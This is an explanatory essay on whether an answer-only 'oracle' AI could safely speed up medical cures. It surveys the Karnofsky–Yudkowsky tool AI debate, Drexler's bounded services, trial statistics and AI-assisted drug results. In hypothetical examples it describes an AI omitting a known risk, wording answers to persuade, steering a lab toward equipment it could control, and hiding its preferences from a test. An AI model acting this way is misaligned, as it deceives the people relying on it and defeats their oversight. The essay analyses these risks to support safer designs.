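# Could an AI That Only Answers Questions Safely Give Us Medical Cures?

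## The proposal and the case for it

An answer-only AI is a system whose only output is answers to people's questions. In medicine, it would supply knowledge, such as the design of a drug, and people would test the drug, manufacture it and give it to patients. Supporters hope this would provide the medical benefits of advanced AI without building an AI that acts in the world. But people would depend on the system to tell them the truth and to leave out nothing that matters.

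Suppose a research team works on Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that damages some patients' hearts years after they catch it. The team asks the system for a treatment. The system names an enzyme that the parasite needs to survive, gives the structure of a small molecule that should block it, and explains in a few pages why the molecule should leave similar human enzymes alone. It does nothing more unless someone asks a follow-up question. Chemists on the team synthesise the molecule, and others test it on infected cells and then on mice. A company pays for trials in patients, a regulator reviews the results, and years later a doctor writes the first prescription.

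Suppose the system's internal estimates also indicate that the molecule may disturb the heart's rhythm, but nobody on the team thought to ask about the heart. If the answer doesn't mention this risk, patients whose hearts the parasite has already weakened could be seriously harmed.

### Terms and history

An answer-only AI used to be called an oracle, and writers who use that name usually imagine something far more capable than any person. A tool AI is built to inform or assist a person who makes the decisions, rather than to pursue a goal by itself. An agent is a system that chooses its outputs for the results they will have. An oracle is defined by what it outputs, while tools and agents are defined by how they choose their outputs, so an oracle could be either one. For example, a system that picked its answers for their effect on the reader would be an agent, even if it only answered questions.

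In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided powerful AI into three kinds. Oracles only answer questions, genies carry out a command and then wait for the next one, and sovereigns act on their own in pursuit of aims that may be long-range. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes for a reading group on the book, summarises his view that each kind could more or less emulate the others, so they differ less in ultimate ability than in how people might keep control of them.

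The proposal is older than the book. The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate, credits the name to Bostrom. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) described the proposal as something people kept reinventing, and objected that answering hard questions well already takes a powerful goal-directed search. In June 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discussed the idea at length in an academic paper, *Thinking inside the box*. They defined an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, reviewed possible methods of controlling one, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

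A few weeks earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had complained that discussions of oracles pictured an agent locked in a box. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) offered a piece of ordinary software, Google Maps, as a better model. The program scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. He called this tool AI and argued that advanced systems could work the same way. Yudkowsky responded to this claim at length.

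In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues returned to the idea in a more technical form in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They observed that the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents, and proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, a system trained to explain what it observes and estimate probabilities. The first of the three uses they foresaw was helping human scientists speed up research, and they named healthcare as an area with much to gain.

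The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute named in Karnofsky's title, addressed medicine directly in September 2025. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* considers restricting what an AI learns rather than what it outputs. Researchers would train the AI only on medical facts and stop at the first warning sign. MIRI would prefer that nobody tried this, but could not honestly call the plan impossible.

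### From idea to approved treatment

The value of an answer depends on how much work remains once the team has it. The table lists the steps that take a drug from first idea to ordinary use and marks whether each step consists mainly of knowing something or doing something. The pass rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which analyzes industry data for 2014 to 2023.

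| Step | What happens | Knowledge or work | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Researchers choose a molecule, in the body or in a germ, through which a drug could change the course of the disease | Knowledge | |
| Candidate | They design a drug that acts on the target | Knowledge | |
| Laboratory and animal tests | They make the drug and try it on cells and animals, looking for effects, poisoning and a safe starting dose | Work | |
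| Phase I trial | Doctors give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to learn whether it is safe | Work | 47% |
| Phase II trial | Up to a few hundred patients take it, and the first solid evidence appears on whether it helps | Work | 28% |
| Phase III trial | Hundreds or thousands of patients take it or a comparison treatment | Work | 55% |
| Approval | A regulator reviews the evidence | Human judgement | 92% |
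| Monitoring after approval | Doctors and companies report harms too rare or too slow for the trials to show | Work | |

Multiplying the four rates (0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92) gives a drug entering Phase I about a 6.7% chance, or one in fifteen, of reaching the market. That is down from 7.9% three years earlier, according to In Vivo's article of the same title, which reports that the dataset covers 10,954 programmes, each of them one drug in development for one disease.

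Other counts are higher. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, give 10% as the benchmark from earlier analyses, but warn that those analyses used short time windows and were biased in how they followed drugs between phases. An older MIT count, reported in Xtalks' *How Many Drugs in Development Eventually Get Approved?*, reached almost 14%. Part of the gap probably comes from what each analyst counts as one attempt, since a drug that fails in four diseases and succeeds in a fifth can be counted as one success in one attempt or one success in five.

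The success rate depends more on the disease than on the method. Citeline's full paper on the 2014 to 2023 data gives rates from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory disease, with cancer at 4.7%. In the MIT count, vaccines against infectious diseases succeeded 33.4% of the time, other drugs for infectious diseases 25.2% and cancer drugs 3.4%. The Chagas team would have picked infectious disease, a field with comparatively high success rates.

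These rates only partly measure whether the original idea was right, because companies also abandon drugs that work but would arrive late in a crowded market, as Norstella points out. Still, Phase II is the hardest step, and it is where a mistaken theory of the disease tends to come to light. Knowledge and work are hard to separate here, because a trial is work that people do to find something out. If researchers knew enough at the start, a trial would only confirm what they expected, instead of disappointing them as it mostly does now.

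Clinical development, which excludes the laboratory years before the first human trial, took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), so the 2024 improvement did not last. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) adds that the idle gaps between trials grew by three months. Worldwide, 79 new active substances reached the market that year. A better molecule does not by itself speed up patient enrollment or a company's decision to start the next trial.

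AI already contributes at the knowledge end of the table, with results that are encouraging but hard to interpret. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared small drug companies that had verifiably used AI with similar companies that had not. In the latest three-year window, the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I 75% of the time, well above the comparison group. They did about as well as the others in Phase II, and too few had gone through Phase III to analyse. Most had used AI to design a molecule against a known target, and fewer had used it to find the target. This may mean that AI so far helps more with designing a clean, tolerable molecule than with choosing the right target. However, the group is small, and success rates across the industry have not changed.

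### The case for the proposal

The argument in favour starts with human control. An agent may carry out a bad plan before anyone has looked at it, but an answer-only AI can only describe the plan. Before the plan can affect a patient, people have to read it, believe it, find money for it and spend years on it, and they can stop at any point. Grace reports a related point from Bostrom, that people who intend to lock a genie up tightly might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

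Medicine suits this arrangement better than most fields. Drug developers routinely test a drug on a small group of volunteers first, whereas a government can't test an AI's advice about a war that way. The trials also follow rules written on the expectation that the drug will probably fail, and about 93% of drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. An AI's wrong answers would go through the same institutions that already stop people's wrong ideas, which have trained staff, legal powers and decades of practice. Karnofsky argued, in a passage about releasing an AI to reshape the world according to supposedly good values, that complex plans usually fail when they lack feedback loops. The three trial phases provide a feedback loop because they expose more people to the drug only as the evidence for it grows.

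The proposal also uses the machine where help is most valuable. If better answers about targets doubled the Phase II pass rate from 28% to 56% and changed nothing else, the overall chance of success would rise from 6.7% to about 13%. The same number of programmes would produce twice as many treatments, with the same regulators and safeguards. The machine might not need to be an agent to do this. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without anything like human agency.

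People would also keep the benefits without having to keep trusting the AI. In the Chagas example, the scientists ask for the rationale, dispute it, find the flaw in the second version and improve the third, so the progress and the understanding are partly theirs. A treatment that has passed its trials keeps working even if its users later switch off the AI or discover that they should never have trusted it. The AI needs to have been right about the drug only once, on a point people can test, whereas an autonomous system that ran the hospitals would have to behave well every day.

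The proposal replaces the problem of building an AI with good values, which nobody knows how to solve, with one that looks much smaller. Bostrom himself allowed that an oracle might be useful even if its goals differed from those of its users.

### Six premises

Written out as an argument, the proposal needs six things to be true.

1. **Separation:** a system can answer questions without acting in the world.
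2. **Sufficiency:** answers, together with human work, can yield cures.
3. **No stake:** the system has no stake in the outcome, meaning no preference, built in or learned, about what happens after it gives the answer.
4. **Candour:** the system is honest, in that it reports its own best estimate even when that estimate is wrong, and complete, in that it includes everything it knows that would change the decision of the person asking, whether or not anyone asked for it.
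5. **Checking:** people catch bad answers before those answers do serious harm.
6. **Restraint:** people keep the system to answering and use the answers well.

If all six hold, people can get cures from advanced AI without an AI that acts, and without taking on a grave new risk. The benefit depends on sufficiency. If that fails, the arrangement may be safe but produce very little. Restraint depends more on the owners than on the machine. Bostrom noted that someone could misuse an oracle that works as intended, and Grace adds that human oversight may be so slow that closely supervised systems lose ground to more autonomous ones.

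The premises do not all have to hold fully, because good checking can make up for weak candour, and vice versa. The Chagas answer, for example, left out a risk to heart rhythm. Trial doctors routinely monitor the hearts of people who take a new drug, so they would have a good chance of catching the problem early, and the team would be disappointed and lose some money. But if the molecule caused a cancer that appeared after fifteen years, no ordinary trial would run long enough to detect it, and patients would depend on the system having mentioned the risk.

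Some invented numbers illustrate the trade. If one answer in ten is dangerously wrong and the checks miss one dangerous answer in a hundred, then one answer in a thousand gets through and harms people. The result is the same if one answer in a hundred is dangerous and the checks miss one in ten. But this calculation only works if the checks catch the AI's bad answers about as often as they catch ordinary human mistakes. An AI with a stake in the outcome might produce exactly the bad answers that people miss, and then drug regulators' long record with honest mistakes would be a poor guide to how well they would catch the AI's.

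## Where answering ends and acting begins

The separation premise is that a system can answer questions without acting in the world. People who defend it often conflate two properties. The first is that the system can act only through its answers, with no control over a bank account, robot arm or internet connection. The second is that it has no stake in the outcome. A prisoner who can only write letters has the first property but may still care a great deal about what the letters bring about. An engineer can confirm the first property by inspecting the equipment, but the second is harder to confirm because it depends on how the system picks its answers.

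### Means and stakes

The two properties can occur separately, which gives four kinds of system.

| | No stake in the outcome | A stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | A map program that displays the fastest route | A system that words its report on a drug so that a company will fund the drug |
| Other means of acting | A laboratory robot that fills test tubes from a fixed script | A system with orders to cure cancer that can spend money, hire people and run laboratories |

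Writers have used "oracle" for systems in both cells of the top row. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom defined an oracle by its output, so their definition covers systems with or without a stake. Karnofsky thought that earlier writers meant the top right cell, whether they pictured an agent locked in a box or one with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully. His own tool AI belongs in the top left cell, as does the Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues.

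The LessWrong wiki entry describes a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, that separates the same two cells under different names. He called an answerer with goals a "True Oracular AI" and those without goals "Oracular non-AIs", because he considered a true AI goal-oriented by definition. Under that definition, a system in the top left cell would not count as an AI even if someone built it.

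An AI that cares only about its answers can still have a stake in the world outside its box. The LessWrong entry illustrates this with an argument from Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness*. An oracle whose only goal is to hold correct beliefs might conclude that its next answer would be more reliable if it turned everything outside its box into computer hardware. If it could act only by answering questions, it would first have to persuade someone to help. Even so, it would not belong in the top left cell, which is only for systems with no preference about anything outside the calculation, including things that would improve the calculation.

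### How much of the decision an answer carries

Even a system with no stake in a decision can take over much of it, depending on the form of its answers. The Chagas team could ask for several kinds of output, and each leaves the team with something different to decide.

A predicted protein structure, such as the shape of the parasite's enzyme, leaves almost every decision to the team, including whether to target this enzyme, what kind of drug to use, and whether to work on Chagas disease at all. If the system gives a compound a 30% chance of working, the team still decides whether that is good enough and what else the money could buy. But somebody has to define "working". A compound can kill the parasite in a dish and still fail to protect a patient's heart, and if the team doesn't specify which result it means, the system's interpretation becomes part of the decision without anyone noticing.

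A system that ranks options can do more of the choosing than the people who use its list. Suppose it scores 10,000 compounds and displays the best 20, from which a team picks one. The system has cut the field by a factor of 500 and the team by a factor of 20, and nobody will look at the other 9,980 compounds. Ranking can also involve a lot of hidden activity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a current example, in which several AI agents run a tournament of hypotheses about new medical uses for existing drugs. A scientist who reads the final ranking may not know how the agents eliminated the losing hypotheses.

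When the system recommends a single drug, the team can only say yes or no, unless someone asks for the reasons and the runners-up. A full laboratory protocol might have two hundred steps, and the chemists can stop at any of them. They would mostly judge whether each step is safe and feasible, because it is harder to tell whether step 140 is necessary when the reason for it may lie in step 180.

When the system's answer is a program, a person makes only one decision, which is whether to run it. After that, the computer carries out the instructions faster than anyone can follow. If the program controls a synthesis machine or sends orders to a supplier, the system can use its answer to do more than provide information. A team that wants the system only to answer questions therefore has to treat code differently from prose, for instance by running it only on an isolated computer or by refusing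 it.

When a system requests a particular experiment, it chooses what to find out, the person decides only whether to get it, and the result shapes the next request. This changes their roles, even though asking for information looks more modest than any of these. Karnofsky had already responded to the objection that collecting data is a way of acting. He argued that a tool treats its existing data as fixed, and if more would help, it can display what it suggests collecting and why. He also thought developers could gradually skip human review of such suggestions in fields where the process had proved reliable. Taken far enough, this would lead to a closed-loop laboratory, in which an AI chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results return to the AI without a person deciding each step. No single reduction in review would mark the point where the system stopped being a tool.

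This order ranks systems by how much of the decision people hand over to them, not by how dangerous they are. A system that recommends a familiar antibiotic takes over more of the decision than one that predicts the structure of a virus's protein, but the recommendation may well be safer than the prediction.

### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky

Karnofsky based his case for separation on how ordinary software works. A tool uses its data to calculate which action would score best on some measure, then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and other actions that scored well. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. In most modern software, programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, so they can have the software display the result instead of acting on it. His examples included Watson, IBM's quiz program, which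 competed on television but could just as easily list its top candidate answers with a score for each.

A tool is not instructed to maximise anything in the world, so he expected it to make ordinary mistakes, such as misunderstanding a question and ranking the wrong option first, but not to trick anyone. He also suspected, without much confidence, that all intelligence divides into these steps, and that even a very advanced AI could therefore run as a tool.

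Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, started from the premise that finding a good plan requires searching over consequences. Hard problems have far too many possible plans for any program to check them all. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how demanding the search can be. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A system that could outdo people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs. Its search would also be incomplete, so its answer would depend partly on which plans were easy for it to generate, not only on what the user wanted.

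Karnofsky could accept nearly all of this, because his tool also calculates which action scores best. A program can score plans by their consequences without any preference about whether someone carries out the top-scoring one. So the first premise isn't enough to make a tool an agent, and the disagreement is about the display.

A driver can understand a route by looking at a map, but people could not understand the answers in Yudkowsky's medical example the same way. The system names a DNA sequence and claims it will produce a protein that cures cancer, and people cannot verify for themselves even that the protein will fold into the promised shape. After a dozen answers that they would "have to take on faith", users would demand plans they could understand. The system would then have to choose among explanations, and choosing well would require predicting what each one would lead the reader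 to believe. It would then be selecting words for their effect on a person, as an agent does, even though it only displays text.

He borrowed an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The prediction has come true, the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing, so the answer scores well on accuracy and price. If the developers score the outcome instead of the accuracy, the system might give false information that leads the patient towards the highest-scoring outcome.

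His argument also depends on the premise that a person who cannot judge a plan is only carrying it out. He never put it in those words, but without it, human approval could provide the safety that the display does not. He admitted that he had made little progress in specifying what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

For drugs, this second premise is too strong. The Chagas team may be unable to follow the reasoning behind a molecule, but it can make the molecule and test it in infected mice. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. People can therefore judge some plans by their results even if they can't follow the reasoning. The premise is more convincing for a plan whose effects all arrive at once, or for the parts of a medical answer that no trial measures.

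In the comments under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Karnofsky proposed that fixed routines with no goals of their own should print the plan and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and only then carry one out. Yudkowsky objected that every action has an enormous number of effects, and people who ask about them mean the ones that matter to people. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A routine that doesn't represent the music as valuable may leave out the loss. The Chagas team has the same problem if it asks about effects in general and relies on the system to mention the heart.

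This is a serious difficulty for the display, but it doesn't prove that the display needs a stake in the outcome. A routine has to contain information about what people value, which is different from having a preference about what they do. A pharmacy's reference program can list the side effects patients most want to know about, and nothing in it favours taking the pill or refusing it.

Karnofsky replied that software developers had repeatedly solved this kind of problem. His example was Google Maps, which doesn't reason as he does but shows him a map that lets him understand what it predicts. Yudkowsky answered with the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting Netflix users' tastes in films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he said its reasons would be much harder to extract. Karnofsky's intuition was that its builders did have good ways of seeing why it recommended a film, but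 neither he nor Yudkowsky offered evidence.

Today's language models partly support each of them. The same network writes both the answer and the explanation. It doesn't generally produce a list of scored actions and pass it to a separate display routine, so developers don't have the fixed display Karnofsky wanted. But his point about execution has held up. A model's text does nothing until someone reads it or connects it to software that carries out commands, and developers can decide whether to connect it.

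### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) offered a defence that allows the system to plan. He argued that highly capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a limited task, that could plan without lasting goals of their own. An engineer designing a bridge plans this way, with limited time and materials and a purpose that ends once the bridge is built.

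A design service could work in stages. One component would turn the client's description into a rough concept, another would turn the concept into technical specifications, and another would repeatedly propose, simulate and score designs. The components could all be far better than people at this work, but none would have the task of improving itself or bringing about a preferred state of the world.

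Drexler applied this to medicine. In an earlier paper, Nate Soares had imagined a superintelligent system assigned to cure cancer, with instructions that did not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler found it hard to see why developers would treat cancer research as a single task for a single system. The research involves modelling cells, developing techniques, running experiments, managing projects and allocating funding. Different systems could help with each, and the law usually requires people to oversee experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients.

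Drexler also proposed a way to remove the incentive to manipulate. Let *p* be the chance that a team follows a piece of advice and *v* the value of the result if it does, with a value of zero if it doesn't. A system optimised for results maximises *p* × *v*, so it can improve its score by being more persuasive. Drexler would instead optimise the advice on the assumption that the team follows it, which means maximising *v* alone.

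Some invented numbers for the Chagas drug show the difference. If the report mentions the heart risk, 50% of teams would go ahead, and their patients would gain 10 units of health because doctors would monitor their hearts. If the report leaves the risk out, 90% of teams would go ahead, but the gain would fall to 8 because some patients would come to harm. Maximising *p* × *v* therefore favours leaving the risk out (7.2 against 5), while maximising *v* favours mentioning it (10 against 8).

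The condition needs careful wording because a prediction routine could calculate several different things, as a commenter pointed out under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the tool argument. It could estimate what happens if people carry out an action or if the program prints it, and it could also draw inferences from the fact that people chose it. Suppose only rich, well-run hospitals accept a demanding treatment. Their patients will do well partly because the hospitals are good, so a system that looks only at hospitals that accepted the treatment will overrate it. Designers would have to make the system estimate what would happen if a hospital adopted the treatment for no special reason, as a randomised trial does.

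Drexler acknowledged that even with the right wording, the options have to be good. He suggested that an oracle should offer several, with different costs, benefits and risks, so that it would not need a single measure of what is best. He added that a decision maker short of time could scan them and make a quick, gut choice. But a gut choice among options that the person can't evaluate gives little more control than a yes or no. This matters less for drug development than for a military crisis, because a laboratory can usually take another week to decide.

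Drexler's argument makes it plausible that a system can plan well without lasting goals, but it gives less assurance about the systems companies will build. He expected developers to remove activity unrelated to the task as they selected for efficiency, but training can also create incentives that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues observed that the leading companies have concentrated on general-purpose agents, which are very different from Drexler's collection of narrow services.

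### A year of answers

Suppose the director of the Chagas laboratory asks an answer-only AI every morning what the team should do that day, and the team does it. After a year, they have followed about 250 answers. The AI has done none of the physical work, but the laboratory's records might look exactly as they would if an agent had run the laboratory by directing its staff. Drexler conceded that the distinction between oracles and agents can blur, since oracles inevitably affect the world through what their clients do.

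A system that keeps nothing between questions cannot store a plan, but it could still follow one using the records its users give it, so memory is a less reliable line between answering and acting than it seems. The director has to explain each morning where the work stands, and if she pastes in the laboratory notebook, the notebook serves as a memory. A system with a stable preference could read Monday's recommendation and continue from it on Tuesday.

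A more useful question is whether the system would give a worse answer today for the sake of a later result. For example, an agent that favoured its own control might recommend an inferior compound because making it would require equipment that the agent could later operate. A system with no stake in later results would recommend the better compound. The laboratory can't tell from its records which kind of system it has, because they don't include the answers the system would have given in other circumstances.

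The director could test whether the system has a stake in the work continuing by asking the same question in two separate sessions, saying in one that the work will continue and in the other that the laboratory closes tonight. The answers should match if she asks which of two compounds is more toxic, but they may honestly differ if she asks what to do next, since a two-day experiment is pointless if the laboratory closes tonight. Matching answers would be some evidence that the system has no stake, though a capable system might recognise the test and hide its preference.

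How people use the system matters too. If the team asks "What should we do today?", it hands over much of the choice of goals along with the plan. A narrower question, such as "Which of these three compounds is least likely to disturb the heart?", leaves the goal with the team. The team's approval is also a safeguard only if it would sometimes refuse. If nobody has refused in 250 days, the answers may all have been good, or people may have stopped examining them. The director could check by adding a harmless but flawed answer of her own once a month and counting how often the staff object. If they never do, the system is in effect acting through the staff, even if it has no stake in what they do.

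## Whether answers and human work are enough to produce a cure

A team can keep control of every decision and still gain little from an AI's answers if something else is holding it back. The premise that answers and human work are enough has two versions. In the modest one, answers lead to some treatments that people would otherwise have found later or never. In the ambitious one, answers lead to most of the treatments that an AI running its own laboratories would produce, and about as quickly. The modest version is enough to make an answer-only AI worth having. But a government or company that gave up agents for safety would want to know whether the ambitious version is also true, because if it isn't, that choice would mean fewer treatments or later ones.

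### What limits cures

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, made perhaps the best-known case that advanced AI could transform medicine. He predicted that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. The AI he had in mind "does not just passively answer questions". It would order materials, control laboratory equipment and work by itself for weeks, and millions of copies could run at once. He meant a virtual biologist that does the whole job, and complained that people often thought he meant a tool for analysing data.

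His evidence requires less than that. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of progress in biology, and he thinks cleverer researchers could make ten times as many. For example, the gene-editing technique CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s, but scientists took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. They were missing an idea, which an answer can provide. Amodei also says an AI could run experiments by controlling robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. An answer-only AI could direct people this way, as it did for the Chagas team that followed its daily answers for a year.

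Amodei doesn't think intelligence is enough by itself, because cells and animals grow at their own speed, clean data are scarce, living things are complicated, and the law restricts experiments on people. He expects a very intelligent system to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. But he is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat some experiments several times to learn things that nobody can deduce.

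In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026) replied that intelligence was never the main obstacle. Javorsky is a physician who has run clinical trials and now works at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI. In a summary of the essay, she describes medicine's great problems as "data-limited, regulation-limited, and incentive-limited". On data, she notes that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so a system that learns from the published literature also learns its errors. Regulation is a limit, she argues, because regulators look at the average patient, so a drug that works very well in 30% of patients may fail its trial. Her example of bad incentives is halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with the help of AI and validated in 2020. Patients still can't get it, which she attributes to the poor profits from selling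 antibiotics.

Of these examples, halicin most weakens the case for an answer-only AI. An AI model identified it as a promising antibiotic, but for years people didn't do enough of the remaining work to turn it into a medicine. A second, equally good answer from an AI would face the same market obstacles.

Amodei and Javorsky disagree even about past progress. Amodei writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, while Javorsky calls cancer mortality largely flat. According to the American Cancer Society's 2025 statistics, the age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, or roughly 1.3% a year. That is slower than Amodei's figure but far from flat, and part of the fall came from people smoking less, which required no new drug. Javorsky also points out that by some estimates medical knowledge was doubling every 73 days by 2020,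 without producing many more cures. This is limited evidence because such estimates tend to measure how much people publish, and a thousand mediocre papers may contain less useful knowledge than the one idea behind CRISPR.

She wants more money for medical AI systems that experts apply to a well-defined problem with good data, such as predicting whether a compound is poisonous. Most of these systems inform a person who makes the decision, so her argument is compatible with the modest version of the claim that answers and human work are enough. She argues against the belief that a far more intelligent system would remove the other obstacles.

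Other writers see obstacles further from the laboratory. Trefethen and Dattani, in their podcast *Hard Drugs*, follow a drug from discovery through testing and manufacturing to delivery, and ask what curing a disease takes beyond algorithms. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, argue that the world economy is too small to support transformative medicine. Amodei is more confident about delivery and says that people generally use new medicines once they exist. Hepatitis C is a counterexample. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, lists sources reporting that antiviral drugs cure about 95% of the patients who take them, but that two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment.

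*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents an economic model in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. An example with invented numbers shows why the last factor matters so much. Suppose that thinking takes up a fifth of the time in a drug project and that the steps must happen one after another. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would still need four-fifths of the original time, so it would finish only 1.25 times as fast. Better answers could speed it up further only if they also removed some of the other work.

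### Whether better drugs would shorten trials

Clinical trials are the largest part of the other work, and Amodei argues that better answers would shrink it. He thinks much of the slowness comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. Drugs that work very well are approved faster, he says, citing the COVID vaccines, which took nine months. In a later interview, he speculated that trials might come to take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, called this a common but flawed idea. Javorsky objects to the vaccine example because COVID runs its course in about two weeks, whereas chronic diseases take decades.

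Standard statistics show what each of them has right. A trial that measures patients on a scale needs roughly 16/*d*² patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual significance threshold. *d* is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients vary. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, and a strong one with *d* = 0.8 needs about 25. If doctors take 16 months to enrol the larger number, they could enrol the smaller one in a month.

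But they also have to follow the patients long enough to see the result. If an infection clears within three months, the trial of the strong drug takes four months in total instead of 19. If the question is whether cancer patients stay in remission for five years, it takes 61 months instead of 76. So Amodei's argument works well for diseases whose outcomes appear quickly and much less well for slow ones. Even for quick diseases, regulators may want more than 25 patients so that they can check for side effects.

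Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by measuring an early sign that the drug is working, known as a surrogate or biomarker, but this sign can improve even when patients' health does not. In the BENEFIT trial, published in 2015, Morillo and colleagues gave benznidazole or a placebo to 2,854 patients with Chagas disease who already had heart damage, and followed them for an average of more than five years. The drug reduced the parasite in patients' blood but did not significantly slow the decline of their hearts.

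AI might help researchers find more reliable early signs. However, as Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out, a system would have to learn which signs are reliable from human trials run at today's speed. The first generation of AI-designed drugs for slow diseases would therefore gain little from this shortcut, even if later ones gained a lot.

### What AI answers have led to

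When Transformer reported on AI drug discovery in 2026, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, and Amodei had just conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. Still, people have tested answers from several AI systems, and the results are evidence about the modest version of the claim that answers and human work are enough to produce a cure.

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further than most drugs designed with AI. The disease scars the lungs, and patients gradually lose the ability to breathe. Insilico Medicine's software identified the protein TNIK as the target and generated molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested the molecules, and doctors in China ran a small, early Phase II trial, which Xu, Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

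The trial randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, mainly to check safety. Side effects were common in every group, affecting 12 of the 17 patients on placebo and 15 of the 18 on the highest single dose. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath, which rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest single dose and fell by 20 on placebo.

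The result is encouraging because the disease normally makes this measure fall. But the groups were tiny and their plausible ranges overlapped: a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres on the drug, and anything from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on placebo. A larger and longer trial could easily find a smaller benefit or none. The case still shows that people can take both a target and a molecule from software and get as far as a positive signal in patients.

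Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues introduced in February 2025, is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Scientists set the research goal in ordinary language, and people test the hypotheses. In one test, the system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. In another, Gary Peltz's group at Stanford asked about liver fibrosis. The system proposed three types of drug, and two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. According to Peltz, the two drugs he picked himself did not work. The liver test included too few drugs to show whether the system chooses better than a scientist, but it did show that the system's suggestions were worth testing.

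The co-scientist's most widely reported result is harder to interpret. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They put the question to the system before publishing their answer, and after two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs. However, an earlier paper by the same group, which the system could read, already contained an important part of the explanation. The system may have reasoned well from that paper, but it had information the scientists lacked when they began.

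Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) used Robin, a system built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and suggested drugs that might do this. After people carried out the experiments, Robin analysed the data and proposed ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased waste clearance in cultured cells. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment to find out why, and the results pointed to a possible new drug target.

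According to the paper, Robin produced the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analysis, while people did the physical work, which is close to the division of labour that supporters of answer-only AI propose. But the result comes from cells in a dish, and benefits at that stage often disappear in patients. A trial of ripasudil should at least be easier to start, because the drug is already in use and doctors know something about its safety.

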